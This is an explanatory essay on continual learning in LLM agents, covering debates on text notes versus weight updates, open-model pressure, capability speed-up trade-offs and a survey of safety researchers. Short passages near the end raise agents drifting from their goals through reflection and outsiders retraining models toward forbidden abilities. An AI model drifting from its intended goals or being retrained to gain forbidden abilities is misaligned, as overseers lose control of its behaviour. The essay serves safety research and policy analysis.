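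Alex Mallen replied that a model could write explanations suited to itself. After working out what a matrix does, it could record the insight in words that its early layers would interpret quickly next time. Reinforcement learning could teach it to try several explanations, notice when one wasn't working and look for another. Mallen granted that current models are bad at this and that the process might be messy and very inefficient. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could compress so many dependent steps into one pass through the layers.

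Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and even a clear failure would apply only to the model tested. ByteDance found that newer models learn faster within a task, which gives Mallen's view some support, but most of the tasks it used probably relied on concepts the models already had. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* partly agrees with Byrnes. It argues that there is a strong case that some parts of effective learning need weight updates, because models handle many interrelated ideas in their context poorly, and it concedes that text-only agents might lose out to competitors.

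Mallen's other point matters more for the order of development. He thinks agents may be able to automate AI research without learning anything as deep as a new branch of mathematics, because the relevant fields already exist and plenty of easy improvements remain. If he is right, storing what agents learn as text could be enough for this very consequential job, even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra.

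### Forecasts for ordinary jobs

Bookkeeping requires much less learning than developing a new branch of mathematics. The suppliers' names, the owner's preferences and the unusual way the firm handles credit notes are mostly information in Byrnes's sense. Subramani and colleagues similarly suggest that a general office worker may not need open-ended learning at all. They cite a Twitter poll by Herbie Bradley in which most respondents expected the first AI that could replace such a worker to learn through a searchable collection of text files.

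Several commentators made the same forecast in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz expected developers to solve continual learning mainly with context and written skills, and thought this would be clear within the year. He argued that because developers release a better model every few months, a company that has trained its own lessons into the weights must repeat the training each time or stay one model behind, whereas notes can move to the new model the same day.

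Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, had been using two new coding agents. One of them remembered from an unrelated project two months earlier that a dataset needed an extra preparation step, and planned for it. Ball saw no reason not to call this learning on the job, although the model's weights hadn't changed. Samuel Hammond thought that learning from context was almost enough and avoided the privacy problems of training on customers' data. But he expected developers to compress what a model learns in a session into a small change to its weights, which they could check against the old model. His forecast therefore supports keeping learning in text for now and combining text with weight changes later.

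These are informal predictions, and people who work with coding agents may see the method where it works best, since code and its documentation are already text. Harvey and Rogo, however, use Trajectory to retrain models for law and finance, which suggests they expect new weights to provide something that notes don't.

### Pressure from open models

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses the hope that companies will not offer agents with unlimited updates to the public. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can enforce a limit, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them as often as they like.

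If an agent built on an open model learned its job far better than the limited ones, customers would have a reason to switch, and the closed companies would have a reason to relax their limits. The strength of this pressure depends on how much more useful the open agent is. The wholesaler is unlikely to run its own retraining system for slightly better invoices, but it might accept the risk for an agent that never needed the same correction twice.

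Developers may also use unlimited learning inside their own companies while selling something safer. They have the expertise to run it and the most to gain from better research agents, and they would have no customers to reassure about internal use. A rule that covers only products would not apply to this internal use, where Subramani and colleagues think the learning would be especially valuable.

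### When a safer method also speeds up danger

The proposal might do harm even if it could work. A better way for agents to learn makes them more capable, and *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* names AI research as the most notable task it would improve. Faster AI research could bring forward every later danger, including weight-based learning. Mallen's argument strengthens this objection because it implies that readable notes might be enough to automate AI research.

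Safer agents would also be easier to sell. One survey respondent warned that continual learning would probably speed up public adoption enormously, making AI companies more profitable and a pause politically harder. Another thought that if agents improve by working, companies will need to deploy them widely to make progress. A firm whose agent has spent two years learning its business would lose a great deal if a government ordered the agent switched off, and would probably lobby against such an order.

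Subramani and colleagues largely accept the concern. They note that clearer concepts can help capabilities researchers too, and that a good test of safe learning gives engineers a target for improving learning in general. A widely adopted advance in capability affects safety more than most safety research does, but it is often unclear whether the effect is good or bad. For example, human feedback and o1's readable reasoning were probably better than many alternatives, but Subramani and colleagues still can't say whether the benefit justified speeding up capabilities.

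Their condition is that anyone who does this work should have a clear account of why it won't speed up AI overall, or why the speed-up is worth it. The second option can be put roughly in numbers. Let a be the number of months by which a project brings dangerous systems forward, p the chance that it makes the industry keep agents' learning readable, and B the value of that outcome in months of extra preparation. The project is worthwhile on average only if

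pB > a

If the project takes away one month of preparation and has a 5% chance of success, readable learning has to be worth more than 20 months of preparation to justify it. If others would soon have invented the same method, the project takes away less time but is also less likely to change the outcome, so it isn't necessarily more worthwhile.

Some of the proposed work should pass the test more easily. Companies already sell agents that keep notes, so a tool that shows which note influenced a payment adds little to what the agent can do. A new method that lets agents learn difficult skills through text is much harder to justify. Subramani and colleagues said they did not plan to carry out any of their suggested projects themselves in the near future.

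### Forethought's wider case

Forethought, which researches how society could prepare for advanced AI, argues for speeding up some capabilities. Its proposal for an international AI project would restrict only training runs that are both very large and aimed at dangerous abilities. It considers the automation of AI research the most worrying of these abilities because such automation could make AI progress extremely fast. Most plans for such a project would put all frontier development under the project's control, including work on systems that could help people manage the risks.

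Governments would meanwhile encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and rapid education. They could offer grants and prizes, build the systems themselves, or promise in advance to buy any system that reaches a set standard. Forethought expects companies to resist this less than a general ban, since they could still do advanced research and make money from it. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they received a share of the benefits. Some of these tools are useful even when a rival has them. For example, a system that finds agreements both sides prefer works better if both sides have one.

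Continual learning fits this scheme awkwardly because it is a general ability. The same memory that helps a forecaster learn from failed predictions would help an AI researcher learn from failed experiments. Forethought also worries that outsiders could retrain a permitted model until it had a forbidden ability. An agent that keeps learning after release might gain one without anyone intending it, especially if it can rewrite its weights. So Forethought's argument supports a narrow use of the Aether proposal, in which governments pay for readable memory in forecasting or policy tools, more than it supports better memory for every agent.

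Forethought published the idea as unfinished work that its author did not plan to pursue, and acknowledged that the problem of retraining might be too hard. Forethought still thought the helpful systems might be valuable enough to justify slightly more risk from dangerous ones. A reader asked how anyone would clearly distinguish AI that can meaningfully do AI research from AI that can't, and the proposal relies on regulators being able to make that distinction at least roughly.

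### What nine safety researchers thought

Subramani and colleagues sent a draft of their series to AI safety researchers with questions about its arguments and proposals. They report answers from nine people, five of whom are named, including Mallen and Nikola Jurkovic of METR. A tenth person allowed only internal use of their answers. Every question was optional, so some results come from only six or seven people. Subramani and colleagues call the survey fairly low-effort and say a better one would include more respondents and more established experts.

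The respondents were generally sceptical that differential development would help safety more than capability. They disagreed about most other things, and their answers all fell on the same side of the midpoint for only three of 18 numerical questions. On those three, they all rated the draft's definition of continual learning at least 5 out of 10, expected such learning to give attackers more ways to retrain a model for harm, and wanted more research to clarify the subject.

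| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Will agents with continual learning be widespread within three years? | Five of seven put the chance below 50%, and three of those below 30% |
| Will the first transformative AI have continual learning? | Four of six put the chance above 50%, and three of those above 70% |
| Will continually learning agents based on language models reflect on their goals? | Eight of nine expected it |
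| Will reflection cause significant goal drift in early transformative agents? | Three of seven expected it |

The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can, by itself, do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. The first two results are compatible, because continual learning could take more than three years to spread and still arrive before or together with transformative AI. If it does, there may be time to influence its design, which will matter a great deal. But the answers to each of the three forecasting questions spanned 70 percentage points. The seven respondents were not a random sample of safety researchers, and even if they had been, a result of five out of seven would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 29% to 96%.

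The respondents may also have been forecasting different things. According to two comments, the draft's definition requires changes in weights, which would exclude an agent that writes skills for itself. Someone who accepts written notes as continual learning could say it is already common, while a person who requires weight changes could reasonably expect it to take another decade. One respondent gave a 40% chance of widespread use within three years, but would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security.

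Subramani and colleagues changed their proposals substantially after the survey, so they don't know whether the scepticism extends to prompt optimization or to the limits on hidden learning. Some of it probably does, because the objection that others will find the best method anyway applies equally to the new projects and the old ones.
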